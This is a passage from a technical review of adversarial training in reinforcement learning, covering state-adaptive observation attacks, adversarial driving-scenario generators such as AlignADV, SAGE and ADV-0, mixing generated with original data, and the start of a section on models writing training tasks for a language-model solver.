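$$x' = x + k\,A,\qquad \lVert A\rVert=1,\quad 0\le k\le K$$

Any existing attack can supply the direction. In the main experiments, the direction is the change of observation that leads the policy towards actions with a lower estimated return. The preserved share affects only the strength of the change.

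A critic, a network trained to estimate returns, determines how strong the attack may be. For a given state and strength, it predicts the return if the attacker uses that strength now and reward-preserving attacks afterwards. A second critic supplies the limit. It learns from attacks of constant strength, so it can estimate the return both without any attack and under attacks of the maximum strength K at every step.

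Suppose these two estimates are 10 and 0, and p = 0.6. The limit is then 6. The program tries 40 strengths, starting at K and multiplying by 0.75 each time. If K = 0.3, the first four are 0.3, 0.225, 0.169 and 0.127. If the critic predicts returns of 2, 4, 5.5 and 7 for these, the highest permissible strength is 0.127, the first with a predicted return above 6. On a bridge, the predicted return would fall faster as the strength increased, so the program would have to go further down the list.

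The attacker draws its strength at random from an exponential distribution that exceeds the permissible value, 0.127, only 1 per cent of the time. The average draw is about 22 per cent of that value, or 0.03, so most training attacks are much weaker than the definition allows. The occasional draws above the limit give the critic data on strong attacks, without which it would have to guess their effects. They also mean that the limit is not strict. Over ten steps on a bridge, the chance of at least one excessive push is nearly 10 per cent.

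### A slower copy as the standard

The critics have to estimate returns for a particular policy. Schott and colleagues use a reference policy, a copy of the policy in training that lags behind it. After each round, the copy's weights move a tenth of the way towards the current policy's weights, so the standard for what is attainable rises gradually as the policy improves.

A weak reference policy lowers this standard. If its normal return is 4 and its worst-case return is 0, an attack has to leave it only 2.4, although the definition would require 6 if the best policy could earn 10. At least one policy can still earn 2.4 under such an attack, but there may be none that can earn 6.

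A weak reference can also make the attacks too mild. Suppose an attack reduces the best adapted policy from 10 to 8 but the reference policy from 9 to 3. The definition permits this attack at p = 0.6, because 8 is more than 6. The reference policy would need 5.4, so the program rejects the attack and the policy never practises against it. (The paper states that relying on a reference policy can only add permissible attacks, which this example contradicts.)

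The critics can also fail when the policy in training moves into states that are rare in their training data. The chosen strength may then drop to zero or jump to the maximum, and the policy may lose its robustness or even its ordinary skill. The critics therefore keep learning throughout training. Their data come from the current policy rather than the reference policy, so each recorded step is weighted by the reference policy's probability of the action divided by the current policy's.

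### What happened on HalfCheetah

Schott and colleagues used one task, HalfCheetah, and attacked only observations. Each run started from a policy with 20 million steps of ordinary training and continued for 30 million steps under attack. They ran three random seeds per setting and tested the finished policies against attacks of various constant strengths.

In a first check, the policy was held fixed. As p decreased, the average attack became stronger and the return fell, and near p = 1 the return was almost normal. The critic therefore adjusts the strength as intended. When the policy was trained, values of p between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good results at all tested strengths, and 0.6 was best.

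Policies trained at one fixed strength did well mainly at that strength and poorly under much weaker or stronger attacks. Training with strengths drawn uniformly at random made policies robust to a wider range of attacks. The policy trained with p = 0.6 earned more reward than the uniformly trained ones at every attack strength in the main comparison, and also without an attack. With two other ways of choosing the direction, policies specialised for one strength sometimes did slightly better, but they did worse in normal conditions or under stronger attacks.

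It is not clear how much of this advantage comes from adapting the strength to the state. The method also draws attack strengths from an exponential distribution, which gives many weak attacks and a few very strong ones, while the alternatives used constant or uniform strengths. The paper does not test the same distribution without the critic, which would separate the two effects. HalfCheetah is also an easy test, because an episode continues even if the robot falls over. Hopper, where one wrong step can end the episode, would be closer to the bridge.

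### An expert driver as the test

STRIVE generates dangerous traffic scenes and then discards those in which it finds no escape. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) instead retrains the generator to produce fewer scenes without an escape. Its system, AlignADV, builds on an earlier method, CAT (2023), which is also the paper's main comparison.

CAT starts from a recorded traffic scene and asks a motion-forecasting network for several possible paths of one other vehicle. As Mei and colleagues describe it, CAT picks the path with the highest product of three probabilities:

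$$P(\text{path}\mid\text{scene})\times P(\text{response}\mid\text{path, scene})\times P(\text{collision}\mid\text{path, response})$$

The response is the path of the car that the policy drives. Suppose the response factor is the same for two candidates. A lane change with a probability of 0.10 and a collision risk of 0.3 scores 0.03, while a wild swerve with a probability of 0.01 and a risk of 0.9 scores 0.009, so CAT picks the lane change. But if the lane change leaves the policy no way to avoid a collision, that only raises its score.

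AlignADV keeps this selection and changes the network that proposes the paths:

1. The network proposes 32 paths for the other vehicle in each recorded scene.
2. A simulator runs each version of the scene with a rule-based expert program driving the car.
3. A path counts as solvable if the expert has no collision and completes at least 85 per cent of its route.
4. Solvable and unsolvable paths from the same scene form pairs. Scenes where all 32 paths are solvable drop out. Where none is, a path on which the expert gets further counts as the better one.
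5. The network learns from these pairs to make the better paths more probable.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation, a technique that first became known for tuning language models. For a better path y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{G(y^+)}{G_0(y^+)}-\log\frac{G(y^-)}{G_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where G is the probability under the network in training, G₀ the probability under its original version, and σ the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If the network doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, the loss with β = 0.05, the value in the experiments, falls only to 0.659. The network therefore has a strong incentive to separate the two much further.

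The tuning reduced the number of unsolvable scenarios from 606 to 20 and raised the solvable share from 96.05 to 99.87 per cent. These figures correspond to about 15,360 scenarios in total, or 32 paths for each of the study's 480 recorded scenes. The count therefore seems to cover every proposed path, probably including those from scenes that the tuning used.

An initial share of 4 per cent may sound too small to matter. But 606 paths are on average 1.3 per scene, and the selection looks for the most dangerous of the 32. One unsolvable path can be enough to spoil a scene. (They may also cluster in a few difficult scenes, in which case the harm is smaller.)

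The remaining scenarios were no easier by the usual measure of danger. The shortest time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other at their current speeds, averaged 0.582 seconds before the tuning and 0.577 afterwards. The paths also stayed about as varied.

### What the better scenarios did for the policy

Mei and colleagues trained driving policies on 382 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic, and tested them on 98 others. Each scene lasts nine seconds. The table shows results as percentages for the recorded traffic and for adversarial versions of it.

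| Training | Crashes, recorded | Route completed, recorded | Crashes, adversarial | Route completed, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65 | 73.69 | 40.31 | 65.77 |
| CAT | 15.95 | 75.73 | 35.77 | 67.68 |
| AlignADV's generator, random order | 14.79 | 77.84 | 33.27 | 70.10 |
| Complete AlignADV | 11.80 | 79.30 | 31.37 | 71.66 |

The complete system also includes a schedule that favours scenes on which the policy will probably fail, so the fairest test of the solvability limit compares CAT with the new generator using scenes in random order. With the new generator, the crash rate in recorded traffic fell by 1.2 percentage points, which is well within the variation between runs (±1.3 points for CAT and ±2.6 for the new generator). In adversarial traffic it fell by 2.5 points, a somewhat clearer gain. Route completion rose by about 2 points in both settings, so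 the policy did not become safer by waiting.

The headline figure of 40.6 per cent fewer training steps is also for the complete system. It counts the steps until the crash rate in recorded traffic first fell below 16 per cent. CAT needed 950,002 steps and the complete system 564,274. The new generator alone needed 692,842, which is 27.1 per cent fewer than CAT.

These savings depend heavily on the chosen threshold. CAT's final crash rate was 15.95 per cent, so it only just reached the target near the end of a one-million-step run. In adversarial traffic, where the target was 36 per cent, the generator alone saved 5.8 per cent of the steps and the complete system saved 30.9 per cent. For route completion in recorded traffic, the generator accounted for 30.0 percentage points of the 32.1 per cent saving.

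Mei and colleagues also combined the new generator with a fixed order based on difficulty and with an order based on the policy's past results. These reduced the recorded traffic needed by only 7.7 and 3.9 per cent, less than random order did. Apparently, a policy can still learn slowly from solvable scenarios if it meets them in an unsuitable order.

### What the expert cannot see or do

The claim that 99.87 per cent of the scenarios are solvable rests on the same expert program that labelled the pairs for tuning. The figure therefore measures how well the generator learned to satisfy that program, and the study reports no test with a different driver.

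Like STRIVE's search for an escape, the expert uses the future movements of all other vehicles, so it can brake before another car shows any sign of turning into its lane. Some scenes that count as solvable could therefore be impossible for a policy without this information, or solvable only by driving very slowly everywhere.

The expert also has a limited set of responses. It brakes to a stop when it predicts a collision from the front or the side, and it accelerates when a car approaches fast from behind and the road ahead is clear. Its steering follows the planned lane, so it never swerves. A scene that a good driver could escape by steering into a free lane therefore counts as unsolvable. The tuning makes such scenes rarer, which gives the policy fewer chances to learn this manoeuvre. Scenes also count as unsolvable, and become rarer, if the expert avoids the crash but braking keeps it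 from completing 85 per cent of its route.

Mei and colleagues suggest replacing the single expert with a group of more advanced ones. A scene could then count as solvable if any of them survives it. This would keep scenes that require swerving, but if all the experts know the future, it would still keep scenes that can't be survived without that knowledge.

### Realism as a substitute

CAT does not test whether a scene can be solved. It relies on the forecasting network to make unlikely paths less likely to be selected, which is meant to keep the scenes reasonable. Two later methods refine this approach. Both use the same simulator and Waymo data as AlignADV, and the research groups overlap.

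*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, which lets the user set the balance between danger and realism. SAGE always ranks a path that leaves the road or breaks the road markings below one that does neither. Among paths that do neither, it compares danger and realism. It trains two networks from the same starting point, one to favour danger and the other to favour realism. It then averages their weights in any desired proportion, so changing the balance requires no retraining. Averaging the weights gave a better combination of danger and realism than mixing the two networks' outputs.

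The first test pitted the generators against a car that simply repeats its recorded path. Lower penalties are better:

| Generator | Collisions | Unrealistic behaviour | Crossing road lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 94.85% | 8.94 | 9.08 |
| SAGE, full weight on danger | 76.15% | 1.43 | 1.08 |
| SAGE, equal weights | 50.41% | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| SAGE, full weight on realism | 16.26% | 0.33 | 0.95 |

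SAGE causes about a fifth fewer collisions than CAT, but its trajectories are much more realistic. The gap in collisions almost disappears against a trained policy that can react: SAGE causes collisions in 28.4 per cent of scenes and CAT in 30.3 per cent. Many of CAT's extra collisions evidently need a victim that takes no evasive action.

SAGE's ablation supports the strict rule. With it, nearly 90 per cent of the paths complied with the map. When Nie and colleagues removed the rule, compliance fell sharply as the generator learned to take shortcuts off the road. When they replaced the rule with a penalty, which the generator could outweigh by making a path dangerous enough, compliance was between the two. This suggests that a test of solvability should also be a strict condition rather than another term in a sum, although nobody has yet compared the two for AlignADV.

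Training on SAGE's scenes produced a better policy than training on CAT's. In SAGE's own most dangerous traffic, the SAGE-trained policy crashed in 31 per cent of scenes and completed 69 per cent of the route, while the CAT-trained policy crashed in 37 per cent and completed 58 per cent. In CAT's traffic the two were nearly equal, with crash rates of 30.7 per cent for SAGE and 29.8 per cent for CAT, so part of SAGE's lead comes from the choice of test. SAGE also gradually increased the danger and frequency of adversarial scenes during training, which may explain some of the improvement.

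In the same experiment, the policy trained with CAT showed signs of excessive caution. In SAGE's traffic, it drove about a fifth slower than a policy trained only on recorded traffic and completed less of the route (58 against 62 per cent), although it crashed less often. Unavoidable collisions in training could explain this. But in Mei and colleagues' runs, CAT raised route completion, so the damage from its harsher scenes seems to depend on details of the training.

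### Aim at the return instead of the crash

A third driving method, ADV-0, changes what the generator searches for. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* introduces the method and argues that a policy can fail without crashing, for instance by stalling at a junction or leaving the road.

 The 2026 paper therefore measures danger by the policy's own return J. Its ideal generator changes the probability of each path y to

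$$P_{\text{adv}}(y)\ \propto\ P_{\text{traffic}}(y)\,e^{-J(y)/T}$$

where P_traffic is the probability in ordinary traffic and T is a temperature. If two paths are equally likely in ordinary traffic, the one with a return lower by T becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. A high temperature leaves traffic almost as it was, and a temperature near 0 always picks the worst path.

Running the simulator for every candidate would take too long, so ADV-0 estimates the policy's return from geometry. It lays each candidate path over the policy's recent paths in the same scene and checks for overlaps and lost progress. These estimates ranked pairs of candidates correctly 80 per cent of the time. The policy's average return was 29.9 under attacks chosen with the estimates and 27.6 under attacks chosen by full simulation. Like AlignADV, ADV-0 tunes its generator on pairs of paths, but it labels the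 path with the lower return as preferred and keeps updating the generator as the policy changes.

Averaged over six learning algorithms and five kinds of test traffic, policies trained with ADV-0 crashed in 24.0 per cent of scenes, compared with 27.9 per cent for CAT and 32.0 per cent for recorded traffic alone. When the generator was fixed instead of continually tuned, the ADV-0 crash rate was 25.8 per cent. About half of the improvement over CAT remained, which suggests that the change of target matters as well as the tuning. A temperature of 0.1 gave the best results. Temperatures near 0 did worse, probably because the attacks were too hard for the policy early in training, and a temperature of 5 made the attacks too weak.

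This objective, like any that only lowers the return, favours unavoidable crashes as long as they are plausible enough in ordinary traffic. STRIVE's results suggest that such crashes are not rare.

ADV-0 proves a lower bound on the return in real traffic, based on how far the generator has moved from its original version. The bound is too loose to be reassuring. With γ = 0.99 and a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between distributions) of only 0.01, it equals the return in training minus 14 times the highest possible value.

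### Errors that the generator will find

Any test of solvability makes some mistakes, and a search for dangerous scenes tends to select the unsolvable paths that the test wrongly passes, because an impossible situation is usually also the most dangerous one available. If a test wrongly passes 1 per cent of all paths and each scene has 32 independent candidates, the chance that at least one candidate is such a mistake is 1 − 0.99³², or 27 per cent. More than a quarter of the training scenes could then be unsolvable.

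The share of solvable scenes should therefore be measured on the scenes that the policy trains on, after selection. A different driver should check them, preferably one that sees only what the policy sees. If the policy keeps failing on a scene, one can train a fresh copy of the policy on that scene alone. If the copy succeeds, the scene is solvable, but perhaps only by a driver that has memorised what comes next. Small random changes to the other vehicles' timing would show whether the solution depends on memorisation. If the copy fails, the scene may still be solvable, but it is a poor choice for training until another driver has solved it.

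## Mix original and generated data

Even a carefully limited generator produces some bad data, so it matters how a training program combines generated and original data. PAADA replaces some steps of a trajectory with altered versions, and can also use mixup, which blends pairs of steps into new ones. AlignADV, the driving system that tunes its generator on an expert program's results, decides at the start of each episode whether to generate a new adversarial scene.

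### Replace part of a trajectory

PAADA's augmentation degree ν is the share of a trajectory's steps that come from the adversarial version. At ν = 0.5, a trajectory of 256 steps has 128 original and 128 altered ones, chosen at random, and no step appears in both versions. Averaged over the random choice, the policy's objective on the combined trajectory τ̄ is

$$L(\theta;\bar\tau)=(1-\nu)\,L(\theta;\tau)+\nu\,L(\theta;\hat\tau)$$

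where τ is the original trajectory and τ̂ the adversarial one.

Appending the adversarial trajectory to the original would be simpler. Zhang and Guo rejected this because the updates might "dramatically switch between very different directions", though they give no measurements. Their objection applies to programs that process the steps in order. Many PPO programs shuffle all steps before dividing them into small batches, and appending then gives the same average update direction as ν = 0.5, from twice as many steps. A clearer advantage of replacement is that the user can choose the proportion of generated data.

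However, ν sets only how many steps are altered, not how much they influence the update. In the earlier maze example, altering the picture at the fork raised the advantage of the recorded move from 2.1 to 4.1. If all steps changed like this one, the altered half of the data would contribute about two thirds of the total advantage in the update.

The 50 initial epochs of ordinary PPO are also a mixing decision, since ν is effectively 0 during them and 0.5 afterwards. They make up only 1.6 per cent of the 3,054 epochs. With one trajectory from each of 500 levels, they contain 6.4 million steps, but with 125 levels they contain only 1.6 million. In Keshari's tests on Heist, PPO policies were no better than random play on new levels even after 8 million steps. The games differ, but a policy trained for only 1.6 million steps may be too weak for its gradients to reveal useful weaknesses.

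### Blend pairs of steps

Mixup, a technique from image classification, makes a new training example by averaging two pictures and their labels. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020) adapted it to reinforcement learning as mixreg in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*. They argue that cropping a picture or covering part of it only produces variations close to the original. A blend of pictures from two training levels lies somewhere between the levels, so it should add more variety.

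For two recorded steps i and j and a random weight λ between 0 and 1, the new step is

$$\tilde s=\lambda s_i+(1-\lambda)s_j,\qquad \tilde r=\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)r_j,\qquad \tilde A=\lambda A_i+(1-\lambda)A_j$$

Button presses can't be averaged, so mixreg uses the action from the step with the larger weight. PAADA picks a_i with probability λ and a_j with probability 1 − λ.

Suppose step i is the correct right turn at the fork, with an advantage of 2.1, and step j is the left turn into a dead end, with an advantage of −6. At λ = 0.9, the blended advantage is 0.9 × 2.1 − 0.1 × 6 = 1.29. mixreg therefore encourages "right", which is sensible because the blended picture mostly shows the fork. PAADA also encourages "right" nine times out of ten, but one time in ten it encourages "left" with the same advantage of 1.29.

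At λ = 0.7, the blended advantage is −0.33, so even mixreg discourages the correct turn. An advantage belongs to one action in one state, and averaging it with another action's advantage can reverse its sign. For this pair, the sign is wrong whenever the fork's weight is between 0.5 and 0.74.

Such even blends are uncommon because Wang and colleagues draw λ from a Beta(0.2, 0.2) distribution, in which values near 0 and 1 are the most likely. In about two thirds of draws, one of the two steps has more than 90 per cent of the weight. They took 0.2 from the range of 0.1 to 0.4 recommended for image classification. Raising the value to 1, which makes all weights equally likely, reduced performance in some games.

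Blending the rewards and advantages along with the images worked better than blending only the images, and it produced a value function that changes more gradually from one image to another. Blending only the images, while keeping the reward and advantage of the step with the larger weight, was no better than plain PPO in some games. So the averaged advantages are useful overall, even though some of them have the wrong sign.

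Blending also affects PPO's clipping, which limits the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. For a blended image, mixreg computes the old probability by averaging the probabilities that the old policy gave to the two original actions. For example, 0.7 and 0.9 average to 0.78 at λ = 0.6. If the policy gives the chosen action a probability of only 0.4 on the blended image, the ratio starts at 0.51 instead of 1. For a positive advantage and ε = 0.2, the objective then rewards raising the probability up to 0.94, whereas the limit would be 0.48 if the old probability were computed on the blended image. For a negative advantage, the clipped objective is flat, so the policy learns nothing from the step. Zhang and Guo do not say which old probability they use for blended steps, so anyone who reimplements PAADA with mixup has to choose one.

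PAADA also pairs steps differently from mixreg. mixreg draws pairs from the entire batch, so most pairs come from different levels. PAADA shuffles a copy of each combined trajectory and blends each original step with the step in the same position in the copy. If each trajectory comes from one level, as Zhang and Guo's set-up suggests, no blend combines two levels, and the method loses the kind of variety that Wang and colleagues designed mixreg to provide.

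### Unequal weights do not favour original data

Zhang and Guo drew λ from Beta(0.2, 0.2) when training on all 500 levels, Beta(0.2, 0.5) when training on half of them, and Beta(0.2, 1) when training on a quarter. They write that shifting the mean of λ helps when training levels are scarce. The shift might give more weight to the original data, which is reliable.

The mixing weights cannot favor original steps over altered ones, because both steps in a pair come from the same trajectory, which already contains both kinds. When half the steps are altered (ν = 0.5), a quarter of the pairs are wholly original, half have one step of each kind, and a quarter are wholly altered. In a mixed pair, the original step is as likely to come from the trajectory as from its shuffled copy. A shuffle that pairs step 10 with step 80 is also exactly as likely as one that pairs step 80 with step 10. Weights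 of 0.1 and 0.9 in the first shuffle give the same blend as 0.9 and 0.1 in the second, so only the evenness of the blend matters, not which side has the larger weight.

The product λ(1 − λ) measures this evenness. It is 0 when one step has all the weight and 0.25 for an even blend. For a Beta(m, n) distribution its mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda(1-\lambda)]=\frac{mn}{(m+n)(m+n+1)}$$

| Training levels | Distribution of λ | Mean of λ | Mean of λ(1 − λ) | Mean weight of original data at ν = 0.5 |
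|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Beta(0.2, 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.071 | 0.50 |
| 250 | Beta(0.2, 0.5) | 0.29 | 0.084 | 0.50 |
| 125 | Beta(0.2, 1) | 0.17 | 0.076 | 0.50 |

The mean of λ changes a great deal, but the degree of blending hardly changes, and it does not even increase steadily as levels become scarcer. Zhang and Guo report no run with equal settings on the smaller sets of levels, so they have no evidence that the shift helps. (It could have an effect if their program takes some quantity, such as PPO's old probability, only from the unshuffled trajectory. That would be an accident of the program.)

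One way to favour original data is to pair each altered step with an original one and give the original more weight, but reducing ν is simpler.

### Bad data after blending

Zhang and Guo present mixup as a way to mitigate over-deviation. In an altered picture, the cheese may now appear on the left while the recorded move is still "right". A blend that gives this step 90 per cent of the weight still shows the cheese on the left, slightly fainter, and usually still has the wrong move. An even blend with a correct step would weaken the error much more, but under Beta(0.2, 0.2) the mixing weight λ is between 0.4 and 0.6 in only about 6 per cent of draws. If both steps are altered, the pair has no original step to correct the error.

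Mixup also does not reduce the total amount of bad data. If a fifth of the altered steps have a wrong label, these mislabelled steps make up 10 per cent of the trajectory at ν = 0.5. After mixup, 19 per cent of the blends contain at least one of them, though with a smaller average weight.

Blending also creates pictures that the game can never show. An average of two frames from different mazes has half-transparent walls, and an average of two frames from the same maze can have two faint mice. Mixreg still improved generalisation on Procgen with such pictures, so impossible data are not necessarily harmful. They probably do little damage here because half-transparent mazes never appear during play and the averaged signal is roughly right for a blended picture.

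Zhang and Guo could have made a better argument for their claim. Wang and colleagues compared a million pairs of pictures and found that networks trained with mixreg responded less sharply to differences between pictures than networks trained with PPO alone. PAADA's search moves a picture by a distance proportional to the gradient where the search stops. A smoother policy and value function usually have smaller gradients, so mixup might keep the next epoch's altered pictures closer to the originals. One could test this by measuring how far PAADA moves pictures with and without mixup, but nobody seems to have done so.

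Mixup raised PAADA's scores in most games, but this only weakly supports the claim, because mixreg also helps without adversarial data. Extra variety or a smoother policy could explain the improvement equally well.

### Interpolate between neighbours

Blending is riskier for robot data than for pictures, because the average of two correct recordings can describe a movement that cannot happen. Suppose one robot passes a pillar on the left and another passes it on the right. The average of their positions is inside the pillar, and the average of their steering commands points straight at it.

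Gao and colleagues tested this on the D4RL recordings of simulated robots, using a tenth of each of 12 datasets. Without augmentation, their base algorithm had a total score of 529.6. Plain mixup reduced the score to 383.4. Blending each step with a neighbour increased it to 619.7 when the neighbour came from the same trajectory, and to 620.8 when the neighbour was the most similar state anywhere in the data. In both cases, half of each training batch was original and half synthetic. The base algorithm scored 849.9 when trained on all the original data without augmentation, so interpolation recovered less than a third of the score lost by using only a tenth of the data.

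Their analysis attributes part of the error to steps near the edge of the data, where a small shift can produce a step outside the range the robot has recorded. Their version of plain mixup increases this risk. It forms the new step as e₁ + λ(e₂ − e₁), but draws λ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. Half of the weights are therefore negative, and a negative weight moves the new step past e₁, away from e₂. At the edge of the data, this can put the new step outside the recorded region. The neighbour methods use only weights from 0 to 0.2, so their new steps always stay between the two recordings. Because the methods differ in both their weights and the distance between partners, some of the damage may come from the negative weights instead of the distance. Ordinary mixup, with weights between 0 and 1, might do better than 383.4.

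Plain mixup sometimes helped. On the recordings of a mediocre Walker2d policy, it raised the score from 41.4 to 60.9, although the neighbour methods reached about 80. The largest losses were on recordings that combine mediocre and expert behaviour. For HalfCheetah, the score on these recordings fell from 86.7 to 52.5, perhaps because averaging two different ways of running does not produce a workable one.

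### Choose between whole episodes

Mixing whole episodes can expose the policy to the consequences of its actions, since every episode runs from start to finish under one set of conditions. Replacement and mixup, by contrast, don't change what happens after an action.

The warning by Schott and colleagues about blended environments matters most when the mixing happens at every step, because the policy then has almost no chance of crossing the narrow bridge. If the program instead chooses normal conditions for 60 per cent of whole episodes, crossing remains possible in those episodes. In the other 40 per cent it is still impossible, and the policy can learn only to avoid the bridge.

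Attacks that each satisfy a constraint can also violate it when combined. Suppose a walker at a crossroads can take a bridge or a tunnel, each worth 10. One attack destroys the bridge and another destroys the tunnel. Under either attack, a walker who knows about it can still earn 10. If the program blends the two so that each route fails half of the time, the best expected return is 5. If the constraint is that a return of at least 6 must stay attainable, each attack satisfies it but the blend does not. Schott and colleagues note that such combinations do not generally satisfy their constraint. Solvability therefore has to be tested on the conditions that result from any blending.

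AlignADV has a fixed schedule for generating new traffic scenes. At the start of each episode, the program picks a scene from its library and generates a new adversarial version of it with probability

$$0.9\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{2t}{T_{\max}}\right)$$

where t is the number of training steps so far and T_max the planned total, one million. The probability is 0 at the start, 45 per cent after a quarter of training, and 90 per cent from halfway on. The policy first learns to drive in recorded traffic, as PAADA's policy first learns from ordinary levels, but the change is gradual.

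The library keeps at most five adversarial versions of each of the 382 recorded training scenes. When the program generates a sixth, it deletes the oldest, because a scene that exposed a weakness early in training may be easy for the current policy. If the program picked all recorded scenes equally often and every episode lasted the full nine seconds, a version made in the second half of training would stay in the library for about 190,000 steps. PAADA is much stricter about old data and makes new altered pictures in every epoch.

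In the remaining 10 per cent of episodes, the program picks a scene from the library, which may be a recording or an older adversarial version. Only one scene in six in a full library is a recording, so if the program picks uniformly, the policy would drive in unaltered traffic in less than 2 per cent of episodes in the second half of training. Even so, the policy trained with the complete system crashed less often in recorded traffic than one trained on recordings alone. One reason may be that each adversarial scene keeps the recorded map and changes the path of only one other vehicle. The simulator also recalculates the consequences of the policy's actions, so no outdated rewards enter the data.

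### Favour scenes the policy will fail

AlignADV does not pick uniformly. Every 25,000 steps, a separate network predicts how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scene, and the scene's chance of selection is proportional to

$$1-\text{predicted probability of success}$$

Running every scene in the simulator for this purpose would take too long. Mei and colleagues instead give the network a "behavioural fingerprint", a list of the policy's steering and acceleration commands in 149 standard situations. The network also receives the policy's intended reactions to 20 moments from an earlier run of the scene, and estimates of how good those reactions are. The fingerprint alone was enough to predict a policy's average success rate to within about 2 percentage points across 146 saved policies.

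This rule makes solvability more important, because a scene that nobody can survive has a predicted success of 0 and therefore gets the largest possible weight. Suppose 2 of 100 scenes are unsolvable and the policy succeeds in each of the others 90 per cent of the time. The unsolvable scenes have a combined weight of 2 and the other 98 have a combined weight of 9.8, so unsolvable scenes make up 2 per cent of the library but 17 per cent of the picks. The rule suits AlignADV only if its generator rarely produces such scenes. A program with a less reliable generator could weight each scene by the probability of success multiplied by the probability of failure, which would favour scenes that the policy sometimes solves and give no weight to unsolvable ones. But a solvable scene that the policy has never solved would also get no weight.

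### Ratios of real to synthetic data

Zhang and Guo tested only ν = 0.5, so evidence on other proportions has to come from related work. The closest work is in model-based reinforcement learning, where a policy trains on both real steps and steps predicted by a learned model. Most of these models are not adversarial, so their errors do not come from a search for the policy's weaknesses.

The proportion of generated data hardly matters if the model is accurate and real data are plentiful. *Synthetic Experience Replay* (2023) compared original recordings of simulated robots with data from a diffusion model. With one learning algorithm, the average score was 59.0 on the original data, 60.0 on synthetic data and 59.2 on an equal mixture. With another, the scores were 62.1, 63.7 and 62.7. All these differences are within the noise. Most of the datasets had at least a million steps, so extra data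 could add little.

In other experiments, too much synthetic data did harm. *Prioritized Generative Replay* (2024) also used a diffusion model, but guided it to generate transitions expected to be informative for the policy. Learning was still efficient when three quarters of each batch was synthetic, but unguided synthetic data helped less at that share. Both versions failed catastrophically at seven eighths. *BiTrajDiff* (2025), which generates trajectories forwards and backwards for fixed datasets, got its best results with an augmented data ratio of 30 to 50 per cent. The gains were small below 20 per cent, and performance declined at 100 per cent. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) used half real data because this worked better than synthetic data alone.

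These results make ν = 0.5 a reasonable first guess, but the harm from generated data depends on the task and on the generator's errors. MBPO, a widely used model-based method, normally trains with only 5 per cent real data and does well on several standard robot tasks. But on two tasks from another collection, in which a simulated hopper and human have to stand, *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) found that the final policy was worse the more generated data each batch contained.

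### Change the ratio during training

The best ratio probably also changes as training proceeds. Lai, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, derived an upper limit on how far a policy trained on mixed data can fall short of the best one. Two terms of the limit depend on the share β of real data. In the simplest case they are

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\beta|A|}{N}\left(\log\frac{N}{\beta|A|}+\log\frac{K}{\delta}\right)}\right)+O\!\left(\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{\beta\delta}{8KN(1-\beta)}\right)\right)$$

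N is the number of real transitions, |A| the number of possible actions, K the number of training rounds, σ the typical size of the model's errors, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ.

The left term is the error from having too little data. For a given N, a smaller real share β means more data in total, which reduces this term. The right term is the damage from the model's mistakes, which grows as β falls. Both terms depend mainly on β/N, so this ratio has a best value, and β should rise as real data accumulate. Very roughly, if a real share of 5 per cent is best with 1,000 real transitions, 50 per cent would be best with 10,000.

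The proof covers a simpler algorithm than MBPO, in an environment without randomness, and assumes a fixed model error. In practice the model improves with more data, which is a reason to trust it more later. Lai and colleagues therefore also looked for good schedules by training a second policy to adjust MBPO's settings during training, with the robot's return as its reward. On all six robot tasks it learned to increase the share of real data over time, and the resulting robot policies clearly outperformed those trained with the original settings. Adjusting only the share of real data kept much of the benefit on almost all tasks. The search requires many complete training runs, so it saves no experience unless the schedule can be reused. *M3* (2024), a method for optimising electronic circuits, simply increases the share of real data as training proceeds.

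This is the opposite of AlignADV's schedule, which increases the share of generated scenes. The two schedules are compatible because the methods generate data for different reasons. MBPO uses a model because real experience is scarce at first. As experience accumulates, the generated data is needed less, but the model's errors remain. AlignADV uses generated scenes because they are difficult, so they become more useful as the policy masters ordinary traffic, and the simulator computes their consequences correctly.

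PAADA has features of both. Its altered pictures are meant to be difficult, which is a reason to increase ν as the policy improves. But their labels may become less reliable as the policy becomes more robust, which would be a reason to reduce ν late in training. Zhang and Guo keep ν fixed, which leaves open whether it should rise or fall. A useful experiment would compare a rising, a falling and a constant ν with the same average.

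## Generate hard tasks for a language model in training

A language model can train on tasks that another model writes. The policy, called the solver, is the model that attempts the tasks. Its state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and a trajectory is one complete answer. The solver's reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The generator, called the writer, creates whole problems rather than modifying existing ones, so there is no distance from an original to penalise. The main control on difficulty is the writer's reward, which depends on how often the solver succeeds.

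### Why the hardest tasks earn the writer nothing

A writer that earned a reward for every failure could simply write nonsense, much as a maze generator can wall in the cheese. Even sensible problems teach the solver nothing if it never solves them. This follows from the usual training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works like PPO but has no value function. The solver attempts each task several times, and the average reward of the group takes the place of the value estimate:

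$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

If the solver succeeds with probability q, the reward has mean q and variance

$$q(1-q)^2+(1-q)\,q^2=q(1-q)$$

This is 0.25 at q = ½ and 0 at q = 0 and q = 1. For eight attempts the advantages are:

| Successes | q(1−q) | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Sum of absolute advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
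| 0 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.109 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.25 | +1 | −1 | 8 |
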